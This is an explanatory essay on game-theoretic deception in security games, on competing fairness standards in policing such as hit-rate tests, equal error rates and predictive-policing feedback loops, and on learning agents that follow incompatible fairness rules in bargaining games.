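Some lies are worth encouraging because deception can benefit the deceived. Gan and Xu's team show this with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. Suppose one suspect commits to an action first, and the other convincingly pretends to prefer mutual silence to every other outcome. The first suspect can then safely commit to silence, the second has to stay silent to keep up the pretence, and each gets 3 instead of 1.

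### Decoys and warning signs

The police can deceive too, and most early research on deception in security games was about defenders. Take the two sites worth 4 and 2 again, but suppose the offender can see where the patrol car is before choosing. Random patrols no longer help, because the offender goes to the other site. The police do best to stay at the richer site and lose 2. If they park an identical empty car at the unguarded site, the offender has to guess again, and random patrols can again limit the loss to 4/3. The decoy stops working once offenders can tell the cars apart.

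A signal that is sometimes false can also deter offenders. Suppose a speed camera works on one day in three. A driver gains 1 by speeding undetected and loses 1 if caught, so speeding is worth 1/3 on average and the driver speeds every day. The police then put up a sign that reads "camera on" and light it on every day the camera works and on half of the other days. The sign is lit on two days in three, and the camera works on half of those. Speeding past a lit sign now gains the driver nothing on average, and slightly fewer false warnings would make it a loss. With that change, the driver speeds only when the sign is dark, about one day in three, and the police need no extra cameras.

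By Sobel's definition, the false warnings are deceptive, because a dark sign would have left the driver with more accurate beliefs. Yet a driver who knows the policy judges the odds correctly. The police have to limit the false warnings, because a sign lit every day would give the driver no information, as with babbling in cheap talk, and the driver would speed every day. The sign also helps only if the police would rather prevent speeding than catch speeders. Haifeng Xu and several colleagues analysed such signals for security games in 2015.

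### A robber with several exits

The patrol models assume that both sides can calculate their best strategies. Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, tested whether programs could learn to deceive, and to resist deception, by trial and error. A robber on a seven-by-seven grid heads for one of several exits. A police supervisor sees every move but doesn't know which exit the robber has chosen, and sends one unit to an exit after each move. The robber wants to find as few units as possible at its own exit. A detour toward another exit may draw units there, but each extra step lets the supervisor send one more unit.

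Both programs learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. The robber's reward fell as time passed and as units gathered at its exit. The police program earned rewards mainly for sending units to whichever exit the robber had just moved toward, whether or not it was the right one. Mareddy and Maity measured the share of units that went to false exits, and compared the learned strategies with simple ones and with an equilibrium strategy from earlier theoretical work. With two exits and no obstacles, the shares were:

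| Robber's strategy | Learned police | Equilibrium police |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 52% | 48% |
| Goes straight to its exit | 28.57% | 24.5% |
| Visits the false exit first | 34% | 32% |
| Learned | 28.57% | 26% |
| Equilibrium | 28.57% | 25% |

Mareddy and Maity write that the learned police did at least as well as the equilibrium police, but in their figures the learned police sent more units to the false exit than the equilibrium police did against every robber. The learned robber also fooled the learned police no more than a robber that went straight to its exit did.

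Even these differences may be due to chance. Police that choose between two exits at random should send half their units to the wrong one, whatever the robber does, but the measured shares for such police ranged from 38.89% to 52%. Each result averages only ten runs, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

With one true exit, three false ones and no obstacles, the learned robber drew 44.44% of the learned police units to false exits, against 57.14% for the straight-line robber. When the exits changed from run to run, the figures were 40.34% and 53.12%. The learned robber did better only when there were both obstacles and several false exits. It then drew 78.23% of the units to false exits, against 57.14% for the straight-line robber, and 72.25% against 52.76% when the layout changed. But the straight-line robber often hit obstacles, which ended its runs early, so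 this comparison partly measures how well each robber could get around them.

The share of misdirected units also doesn't measure how many units the robber meets, which is what matters to it. A robber that takes 7 steps and draws 2 units to a false exit meets the other 5 at its own exit. A robber that takes 15 steps and draws away 9 misdirects a much larger share, but meets the other 6. Showing that the deception worked would require reporting how many units were waiting when the robber arrived.

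The setting is also much simpler than a real pursuit. The police always know where the robber is but can't stop it on the way, and units reach any exit immediately. The robber can't switch exits once it has chosen one. The two programs trained against each other, so the police program had many chances to learn this robber's habits. A real control room would rarely have those chances with an offender it was seeing for the first time.

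## Which fairness should policing satisfy when offenders respond?

The patrol models in the last section contain only police and offenders. Real police also stop many innocent people, and a patrol that finds a lot of contraband may do so by searching the innocent members of one group far more often than those of another. People who agree that this matters still disagree about what the police should equalize. As Starr (2015) argues in *Explaining Race Gaps in Policing*, different statistical comparisons between racial groups imply different ideas of equality. Four standards are common:

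- Equal search rates: police search the same share of each group.
- Equal hit rates: the same share of searches finds something in each group.
- Equal error rates: innocent people in each group have the same chance of wrongful punishment, and guilty people have the same chance of escaping it.
- Equal deterrence: offending raises a person's chance of punishment by the same amount in each group.

Like the rules for dividing gains, the standards of fairness for policing are each defensible and often conflict. Choosing between them is harder in policing because people decide whether to offend partly based on how likely the police are to catch them. A rule that changes whom the police search therefore also changes who offends.

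### The hit-rate test

In 1993, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the Maryland State Police, alleging that troopers used race to decide whom to stop and search. The settlement required the police to record their searches. Black drivers made up about 18% of motorists on Interstate 95 in Maryland, but 63% of those whom troopers searched there between January 1995 and January 1999.

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, asked whether prejudice explained the gap in search rates. Troopers who only wanted to find drugs might also search one group more often if its members were more inclined to carry them. Comparing search rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because troopers see many things that aren't recorded, such as nervous behaviour.

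The model lets both drivers and police respond. Suppose a driver in one group who carries drugs gains 1 if the police don't search the car and loses 9 if they do. Carrying is worthwhile only if the police search fewer than one in ten drivers in that group. In a second group, a driver loses only 4 from a conviction, so carrying is worthwhile until the police search one in five. A trooper gains 1 from each find and loses 0.3 on each search, so searching is worthwhile only if more than 30% of drivers carry drugs.

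In equilibrium, 30% of each group carry drugs, and the police search 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. If more than 30% of a group carried, the police would search all its members, and carrying would no longer be worthwhile. If fewer did, the police would stop searching the group, and more of its members would start to carry. Unprejudiced police therefore search the two groups at different rates but find drugs in the same share of searches (the hit rate).

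Now suppose that troopers dislike the second group, so that searching its members costs them only 0.2. They will search until only 20% of that group carry drugs, so the hit rate falls to 20%. The search rate stays at 20%, because the drivers' gains and losses determine it. In this model, prejudice changes hit rates but not search rates, which is why Knowles and his co-authors could test for it without knowing everything the troopers saw.

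On I-95, troopers found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched, 32% of the white drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers. Knowles and colleagues concluded that these rates were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers but suggested prejudice against Hispanic drivers, though the sample included only 97 Hispanic drivers.

The ACLU's lawyers had instead argued that nearly equal hit rates across the state made the racial imbalance "unnecessary to successful drug interdiction". Knowles and colleagues found this ironic, but the two arguments are compatible. If hit rates are equal, moving a few searches from Black drivers to white drivers does not reduce the number of finds. Moving many searches might reduce it, because drivers would respond.

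The result also depends on what counts as a hit. According to *Is Racial Profiling a Nondiscriminatory Policing Strategy?*, a chapter in a law and economics textbook, searches on I-95 found felony quantities of drugs on 13% of the Black drivers searched and 3% of the white drivers searched. By the same test, police who cared only about finding felony quantities would be biased against white drivers.

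The chapter also describes a court that reasoned from hit rates. Ninety Black women sued over customs searches at Chicago's O'Hare airport, citing national figures that officers X-rayed 6.4% of Black women and 0.73% of white women. The court noted that strip searches had found contraband on 27.6% of Black women and 19.5% of white women, and inferred that officers needed a similar degree of suspicion for both groups. The comparison was loose because the first pair of figures covered X-rays and the second covered strip searches. The women lost on a different ground, that the managers they had sued were not liable for discrimination by inspectors.

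### How equal hit rates can hide bias

Suppose that half of white drivers have a 20% chance of carrying drugs and the other half a 40% chance, and that the police can tell which is which. For Black drivers, the chances are 20% and 60%. The police search every Black driver but only the white drivers with a 40% chance. Both groups then have a hit rate of 40%, even though the police search Black drivers with a 20% chance of carrying drugs but not white drivers with the same chance.

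A hit-rate test can also find bias where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either 1% or 50%. If the police search everyone whose chance is above 10%, their hit rates are 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. The test would find bias against Black drivers, although the police apply the same standard to everyone. It fails because bias depends on how suspicious a driver must be before the police will search them, while a hit rate is an average over everyone they search.

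In the model of Knowles and colleagues, this problem disappears because drivers' responses make every type of driver equally likely to carry drugs. The test therefore depends heavily on how drivers respond. Antonovics and Knight, in *A New Look at Racial Profiling*, showed that the test can fail under other reasonable assumptions. Dharmapala and Ross, in another paper called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, allowed for drivers whom the police rarely see and for more than one level of offence. They found that the I-95 data were consistent both with prejudice against Black men and with no prejudice. Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defended the model with further evidence from Maryland.

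The choice of road mattered too. Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, reproduced the original result and then added the searches that the Maryland State Police had made elsewhere:

| Searches | White hit rate | Black hit rate | Hispanic hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-95, 1995–99 (original result) | 32% | 34% | 11% |
| All Maryland, 1995–99 | 35% | 29% | 10% |
| I-95, 1995–2006 | 28% | 26% | 8% |
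| Rest of Maryland, 1995–2006 | 41% | 29% | 9.5% |

The gap between white and Black drivers was large away from I-95. Differences between locations explained only about a fifth of the statewide gap. Sanga suggests that the police may have changed their behaviour on I-95, the subject of the lawsuit. If so, the original data came from the place where the police had most reason to look unbiased.

A newer test, proposed by Gaebler and Goel (2024) in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combines search rates with hit rates. It infers bias against a group only if the police search that group more often and a smaller share of those searches find contraband. Suppose the police apply the same standard to two groups. If one group is generally more likely to carry contraband, both its search rate and its hit rate will be higher. If it is generally less likely to, both will be lower.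 A higher search rate with a lower hit rate therefore implies that the police apply a lower standard of suspicion to that group.

The proof assumes that one group's share of drivers rises or falls steadily as the probability of carrying contraband rises. Simoiu and colleagues had already described a case that breaks this assumption. In it, police search 71% of one group with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of another with a hit rate of 44%, yet they apply the lower standard to the second group. This can happen if guilt is harder to recognize in the first group, for instance because its innocent members expect discrimination and look nervous. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and police stops, and that moderate departures from it did little harm. Across 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies, their test indicated discrimination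 against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32.

Defenders of the police often reply that search rates differ between racial groups because offending rates do. *The Myth of Racial Profiling*, an opinion article in City Journal, objects that critics treat high rates of minority stops as proof of racism without ruling out this explanation. The objection is fair when critics only compare search rates, but it doesn't explain why the extra searches find less contraband. In *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, Feigenberg and Miller compared highway troopers in Texas and found that those who searched more often were no less likely to find contraband in each search. They concluded that troopers could equalize search rates between racial groups, keep the total number of searches the same and find at least as much contraband. Their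 estimate assumes that drivers would not change their behaviour in response.

### When equal search rates reduce crime

The searches that find the most contraband may not prevent the most crime. In an early draft, Knowles and colleagues calculated that making the police search both races at the same rate would reduce efficiency. By December 1999, they reported in a revised version that colour-blind policing could sometimes work better. In *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, Persico (2002) worked out exactly when forcing the police to treat two groups more equally reduces total crime.

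The answer depends on how many people in each group are close to changing their minds about offending. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and police can make 200 searches in total. Without searches, 400 people in group A and 360 in group B would offend. Because others hear of the risk, each search deters an average of 0.5 offenders in group A and one in group B.

Police who want as many finds as possible will search whichever group has more offenders, until both groups have the same number. They end up making 160 searches in group A and 40 in group B, with 320 offenders in each. If a rule requires 100 searches in each group, the number of offenders rises to 350 in group A and falls to 260 in group B, so the total drops from 640 to 610.

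The same rule raises crime if searches deter group A more than group B. In the second example below, 400 people in group A and 260 in group B would offend without searches. Each search deters one person in group A, but it takes two searches to deter one person in group B.

| | Searches in A and B | Offenders in A and B | Total offenders | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, police maximize finds | 160 and 40 | 320 and 320 | 640 | 64 |
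| Example 1, equal search rates | 100 and 100 | 350 and 260 | 610 | 61 |
| Example 2, police maximize finds | 160 and 40 | 240 and 240 | 480 | 48 |
| Example 2, equal search rates | 100 and 100 | 300 and 210 | 510 | 51 |

In both examples, finds rise and fall with crime. A police force that measured its success by its finds would look worse after the reform that reduced crime and better after the reform that increased it.

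In Persico's model, these responses depend on legal earnings, because people with poor prospects of honest work have less to lose by offending. His conditions concern how earnings are distributed in the two groups. Equal search rates are more likely to help if few people in the heavily searched group would change their decision about offending in response to a small change in the risk of being searched.

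Equal search rates do not minimize crime in these examples either. In the first, the police would minimize crime by making all 200 searches in group B, which would leave 400 offenders in group A and 160 in group B, or 560 in total. Few people would call it fair to search only the group that offends less, and individual officers would resist it because they could find far more offenders in group A.

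This also weakens the hit-rate test. *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (Dominitz and Knowles, 2005) shows that unbiased police who want to minimize crime need not have equal hit rates across groups. One can still infer bias when police search one group more often and find less, but only with further assumptions about how strongly each group responds to policing.

### Recruiting around a known rule

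In Persico's model, each offender decides whether to commit a crime. A smuggling organization can also choose who carries its goods, and a public fairness rule gives it useful information. *Profiling, Screening and Criminal Recruitment* (Cotton and Li, 2013) models such an organization and an officer at a checkpoint.

Suppose travellers belong in equal numbers to groups A and B, and the officer can screen 30% of them. Getting a courier through is worth 1 to the organization. Recruiting a courier costs it 0.3 in group A and 0.1 in group B. With no rule, the officer screens 20% of group A and 40% of group B. The organization then expects 0.5 from a courier from either group. It recruits from both groups equally often, and the officer catches 30% of its couriers.

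If the law requires equal screening, the organization knows that couriers from group B face no extra risk, so it always recruits there and expects a payoff of 0.6. The officer screens 30% of each group and still catches 30% of couriers. The rule therefore stops no more smuggling than before, and it saves the organization money.

A weaker rule that allows a gap of at most 19 percentage points between the groups' screening rates does better. Under this rule, the officer screens 20.5% of group A and 39.5% of group B. Couriers from group B are slightly more profitable, so the organization always uses them, and the officer catches 39.5% of them. The rule works like the public commitments in patrol games because it makes the offender's best choice predictable while leaving the officer most of the freedom to respond.

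In 2003, the US Department of Justice banned racial profiling in routine federal policing but made exceptions for border control and national security, where it thought the stakes were too high. The ACLU wanted the exceptions removed, arguing that watching what people do works better than judging them by race, religion or national origin. Cotton and Li largely support the exceptions, but their reason is that organizations plan these crimes, not that the stakes are high. Their main result leaves out some drawbacks. Innocent travellers from group B still face almost twice as many screenings as those from group A. The officer must also know how much it costs to recruit couriers, and would screen the wrong group more if the organization found a cheap source of couriers in group A without the officer knowing.

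### Equal error rates when behaviour responds

Courts and parole boards face a similar choice when they decide how much evidence to require. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often.

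Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved that these demands generally conflict. If c is a group's crime rate, T the share of guilty people whom a court convicts and F the share of innocent people whom it convicts, then the share of convicted people who are guilty is

cT / (cT + (1 − c)F).

If two groups have the same conviction rate for guilty people and the same conviction rate for innocent people, the share of convicted people who are guilty can be equal across the groups only if they have the same crime rate or the court never convicts an innocent person. The proofs of this result treat crime rates as fixed, so they give no reason to prefer one standard of fairness to another.

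In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020), people choose whether to offend after learning the court's rule. Innocent people can still be convicted, so the deterrent is T − F, where T is the chance of conviction for someone who offends and F is the chance for someone who doesn't. Raising F weakens the deterrent as much as lowering T by the same amount.

Suppose the evidence against guilty people is strong in 60% of cases, moderate in 25% and weak in 15%. For innocent people, the figures are 2%, 10% and 88%. If the court convicts only on strong evidence, guilty people are 60 − 2 = 58 percentage points more likely to be convicted than innocent people, and this gap is the deterrent. Also convicting on moderate evidence raises it to 85 − 12 = 73 points. Convicting everyone reduces it to zero, because obeying the law no longer protects anyone from conviction.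 Convicting on strong or moderate evidence therefore minimizes crime in every group, however many of its members are tempted to offend. Because the court applies the same standard of evidence to every group, both error rates and the deterrent are equal across groups.

Suppose that, under this rule, 30% of one group and 10% of another offend. A person with moderate evidence against them then has a 52% chance of being guilty in the first group and a 22% chance in the second. A court that convicted whenever guilt was more likely than not would convict the first person and acquit the second. This policy would be more accurate if crime rates were fixed. But the deterrent in the second group would fall from 73 points to 58, and more of its members would offend. Jung and colleagues explain that people can't control their group's crime rate, so punishing them for it doesn't encourage honesty.

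By the formula above, 75% of the people the crime-minimizing rule convicts in the first group are guilty, but only 44% in the second. A court that wanted to protect the innocent as well as reduce crime would demand stronger evidence. The result also requires evidence to be equally informative in both groups. If fingerprints or witnesses are less reliable for one group, equal error rates may no longer minimize crime.

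Jung and colleagues add police who decide whom to inspect and want as many successful inspections as possible. The court should still equalize error rates among the people the police inspect, but this doesn't equalize them among everyone. If the police inspect 16% of one group and 4% of another, and the court convicts 12% of the innocent people inspected in each group, it wrongly convicts about 1.9% of all innocent people in the first group and 0.5% in the second.

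### Patrols that generate their own evidence

All these standards need data on crime, and the police collect much of it wherever they are. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses past incidents to direct patrols and is then updated with what those patrols find.

They model the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day, the police draw a ball and patrol the district of that colour. If they discover a crime, they return the ball and add another of the same colour. The software gets no record of crimes in the district the police did not patrol.

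If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the initial records. If the rates differ even slightly, the police end up patrolling only the district with the higher rate. For example, if the chance of discovering a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second, although dividing them in proportion to those rates would send 52% there.

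The problem comes from counting discoveries without accounting for the number of patrols. A district with nine times as many patrols produces about nine times as many discoveries even if it has no more crime. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard discoveries more often in heavily patrolled places. If the police spend 90% of their time in district A and 10% in district B, the software discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. If the two districts have equal crime, the software then records about the same number of discoveries in each.

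In simulations with drug data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn model sent all patrols to the busier of two districts, which should have received 56.7%. The corrected model settled near that share. Crimes that residents report also help, because they don't depend on where patrols go. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 60% of patrols. This assumes that residents everywhere report crimes equally well, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

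The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes followed by aftershocks. But the simulated offenders never react to patrols. If they did, discoveries would fall in the heavily patrolled district, which might slow the feedback loop, while crimes that moved to the other district would go unrecorded. Sending patrols in proportion to crime is only one possible goal, and in the examples above it would not have minimized crime.

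### Predictive policing in use

Real patrols have given weaker evidence of bias than the simulations. PredPol's developers reported in 2015 that patrols following its forecasts reduced crime by about 7% in a Los Angeles field trial, and a later analysis of the trial found no significant change in the racial mix of arrests. This is some evidence that the software was no more biased than the human analysts it replaced, but it doesn't show that the patrols were unbiased, because the software and the analysts could have sent officers to the same neighbourhoods. The city's police stopped using the program in 2020, citing costs, after their inspector general could not establish whether it worked.

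Developers can also build a fairness standard into the forecasts. Brantingham, an anthropologist who helped develop PredPol's method, and several co-authors added a penalty that pushes each demographic group's share of patrols toward its share of the population, and tested it on crime data from Indianapolis. The penalty amounts to requiring equal patrol rates, so its effect on crime depends on the responses that Persico describes, which can't be learned from past records alone.

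Reducing patrols also has drawbacks. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) found that larger police forces in American cities prevent homicides, with the greatest benefit per person for Black residents, but also make more arrests for minor offences. Black residents, who gain most from this protection, may therefore also bear much of the burden of these arrests.

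The European Union's AI Act restricts the information that police may use and does not require equal rates of any kind. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

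The ban fits the reasoning of Jung and colleagues, since people can stop offending but mostly can't change their profile. It generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, although civil-liberties groups had campaigned for a ban on those too. A police force can therefore still use software that sends patrols back to the same streets, and the ban doesn't require the force to correct its records for where the patrols have been.

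## Learning agents with incompatible ideas of fairness, 2017–2022

Two companies that separately train software to negotiate for them may never discuss what counts as fair before the programs negotiate. Each program applies whatever standard it learned in training, and any difference between the standards may only show when the two fail to agree.

Most of these programs use reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more reward. When several programs learn in the same environment, each one's rewards also depend on what the others have learned.

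### Games with one cooperative outcome

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most headline results with several learning programs came from zero-sum games, where a clear winner makes progress easy to measure. Researchers who turned to cooperation mostly chose games where it was obvious what counted as cooperating, which made them almost as easy to score.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two simulated wolves to chase prey. A wolf could catch the prey alone, but both earned more if they were close together at the capture. Depending on the settings, the payoffs from the wolves' learned behaviour matched those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Chicken. In Stag Hunt, cooperation is best for both but risky if the partner may not join in. In Chicken, each wants the other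 to give way, and both do worst if neither does.

Another standard test is the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. A red and a blue player move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both players do well if each takes only its own colour, but they average zero if both take every coin they can.

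Selfish learners do badly in these games because the gain from cheating is immediate and the damage comes later, which was a hard enough problem to start with. But the games leave out the question of who should get more. Two players who learn to leave each other's coins alone do equally well, and no other outcome looks like cooperation, so they have nothing left to dispute. Much of the field still leaves this question out. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of work on cooperating with unfamiliar partners assumes that all the agents share a single reward.

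### Guilt and envy as rewards

One way to make learning agents cooperate is to give them a dislike of inequality. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed a formula for this in 1999 to explain how people behave in experiments. If agent i receives r_i and there are N agents, its utility is

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents j. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, and the β term is a penalty for having more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, informally call them envy and guilt.

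In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, testifying against a silent partner gives the suspect 5 and the partner 0. With β = 0.5, guilt reduces the 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 each gets if both stay silent. A suspect that feels this guilt therefore stays silent if it expects its partner to do the same.

The formula compares final payoffs, but learning agents collect rewards at different times. An agent that has just eaten an apple is not necessarily better off than one that ate an apple a second earlier. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which old rewards gradually fade, and let every agent see all the totals.

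Groups of five agents played two games, and selfish agents failed in both. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that the agents pick bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river and everyone had more to eat. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent could preserve the orchard by fining greedy agents, although the fines used up a large part of the gains. Guilt and envy helped because the penalty came at the moment of overeating or shirking, and the benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed it.

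Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". They infer this from Cleanup, where cooperation required the whole group to feel guilt. An agent with guilt but no envy is penalized only when it is ahead, so if it has eaten more apples than its partner, it has a reason to go and clean. A selfish partner has no such reason and can stay in the orchard, eating the apples the cleaning produces.

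Envy protects against this, but it also commits the agent to one idea of fairness. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5. An agent with that α who was offered the 2 in the utilitarian agreement of (8, 2) from the first section would value the agreement at 2 − 5 × 6 = −28 and would prefer no agreement. The same is true for any α above 1/3. A partner who sincerely believes in maximizing the total would look like a cheat to this agent.

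### A concert with two fair choices

Stastny and colleagues built a game around this kind of dispute. Two friends each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. Their payoffs are 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. They can also agree to toss a coin that both can see.

| Agreement | Average payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
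| Always Bach | (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Fair coin | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Always Stravinsky | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule picks Bach, and the egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky. The Nash rule picks the coin flip. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does too, because the coin flip gives each friend three quarters of their best possible payoff.

The dispute arises because the payoffs are asymmetric. If they were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would give each friend 2.5 on average, and every impartial rule would select it.

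If the first friend insists on the largest total and the second on equality, one goes to hear Bach and the other Stravinsky, and both get nothing. This can happen even if neither is greedy. If the first friend sincerely believes in equality and the second in the largest total, each follows the rule that favours the other, and they still go to different concerts.

### Training together and training apart

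To find out whether learning agents run into this trouble, Stastny and colleagues compared four environments:

| Environment | Can an agent gain by cheating? | Do the agents prefer different agreements? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated concert game | No | Yes |
| Bargaining version of the Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on one coin together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the other. Always taking the joint coin gives the largest total reward, but one player benefits more from it. A rule that accounts for equality as well as the total lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take its own coin.

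The agents learned by one of two methods. The first was LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent estimates how each adjustment will change what its partner learns next, and how that will affect its own reward. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat without being given a fairness rule. They cooperate as long as their partner does and respond to defection with defection.

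The second method was a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). It trains a pair of policies that together maximize a fairness rule, and a separate punishment policy. During play, the agent compares the partner's actions with the cooperative policy. If the partner gains too much by departing from it, the agent punishes for a while and then returns to cooperation. The original method always maximized the players' total reward. Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose the rule, and used both the utilitarian rule and an inequality-averse rule that subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' rewards.

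They then compared pairs of agents trained together with pairs trained separately. Each pair scored 0 if cooperation failed and 1 if its outcome was the best possible under at least one of the experiment's rules. In the concert game, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both score 1. A high score therefore means that the agents reached some defensible agreement, whichever one benefited.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents mostly cooperated as well as agents trained together. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same rule and sharply when they followed different rules.

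The LOLA results for the concert game are the most worrying for a designer because some training runs settled on one concert and some on the other, although the method and the game were the same. Two companies could buy the same learning program, specify no standard of fairness, and still end up with agents that can't agree.

In the bargaining Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents, and the ones that Stastny and colleagues labelled "utilitarian" differed only a little from the rest. Pairing the two types therefore provides little evidence about a real clash of rules. In the concert game, some amTFT agents trained for the largest total payoff learned to choose Stravinsky, and the experimenters discarded them. A company that didn't check might deploy such an agent believing that it followed the rule it was trained to follow.

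### Mistaking a fairness rule for cheating

Agents using amTFT failed in different ways in the two bargaining games. In the concert game, an agent that goes alone to hear Stravinsky gets 0 instead of 1. Its partner doesn't see it gain from the mismatch, so the partner doesn't classify the choice as cheating. The partner then has no response and goes back to Bach every time.

In the bargaining Coin Game, a player gains by taking its own coin, and an inequality-averse player does so to even out the rewards. Its utilitarian partner compares the move with what a utilitarian would have done, classifies it as defection and punishes it. The punishment is severe because Stastny and colleagues replaced the original selfish punishment with one that minimizes the punished player's reward. The punisher can stop either player from collecting anything by refusing to move.

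The average score was 0.12 with a utilitarian first agent and an inequality-averse second agent, and 0.92 when they swapped rules. This may be because one player benefits less from the joint coin. If the player who benefits less is inequality-averse, it takes its own coin and its partner punishes it. If that player is utilitarian, it always goes for the joint coin, even though its partner would have allowed it more, and neither has anything to punish.

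Conflicting fairness rules therefore do the most damage when each agent follows the rule that favours itself. This is also the most likely combination, given that people in bargaining experiments tend toward the standard that benefits them.

### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues argue that an agent should treat disagreement about fairness differently from cheating. They call an agent norm-adaptive if it can follow different rules in different circumstances. Their version of amTFT works like this:

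1. The designer gives the agent a set of acceptable rules, and the agent starts with one of them, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If the partner departs from that rule, the agent first checks whether the partner is merely following a different fairness rule. If so, the agent draws again from its own set.
3. If no such rule explains the partner's behaviour and the partner is gaining from it, the agent punishes.

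If two agents in the concert game both accept the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, and draw again at random after each mismatch, they have an even chance of matching each time. On average they waste one round before they agree, so they lose about 5% of the gains in the experiments' 20-round games. They are equally likely to settle on either concert, so their average payoffs in the remaining rounds are 3 and 1.5, the same as from the Nash rule's coin toss.

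In the experiments with the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. The results for the bargaining Coin Game were:

| | Agent 2 utilitarian | Agent 2 inequality-averse | Agent 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Agent 1 inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agent 1 accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

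One agent that accepts both rules is enough to recover most of the lost score. The score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if the second agent accepts both, and to 0.91 if the first agent does.

### The exploitability–robustness trade-off

The scores don't show which agent gave way. An agent that accepts both rules switches whenever its partner follows a different one, so if the partner accepts only one rule, the agent always ends up with that rule. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness (the ability to avoid breakdowns) and exploitability.

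The trade-off makes the choice of a rule set a game in its own right. In the concert game, suppose that agent 1 either insists on the utilitarian rule or accepts both rules, and that agent 2 either insists on the egalitarian rule or accepts both. Leaving out the first few mismatches, the payoffs per round are:

| | Agent 2 accepts both | Agent 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 accepts both | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
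| Agent 1 insists on the largest total | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

This is a game of Chicken. Against a flexible partner, insisting raises agent 1's payoff from 3 to 4 and agent 2's from 1.5 to 2. Against a partner that insists, insisting lowers either agent's payoff to zero. If q is the chance that agent 2 insists, agent 1 gets an average of 4(1 − q) by insisting and 3(1 − q) + 2q by being flexible, so insisting is better when q is below one third. The same threshold applies to agent 2.

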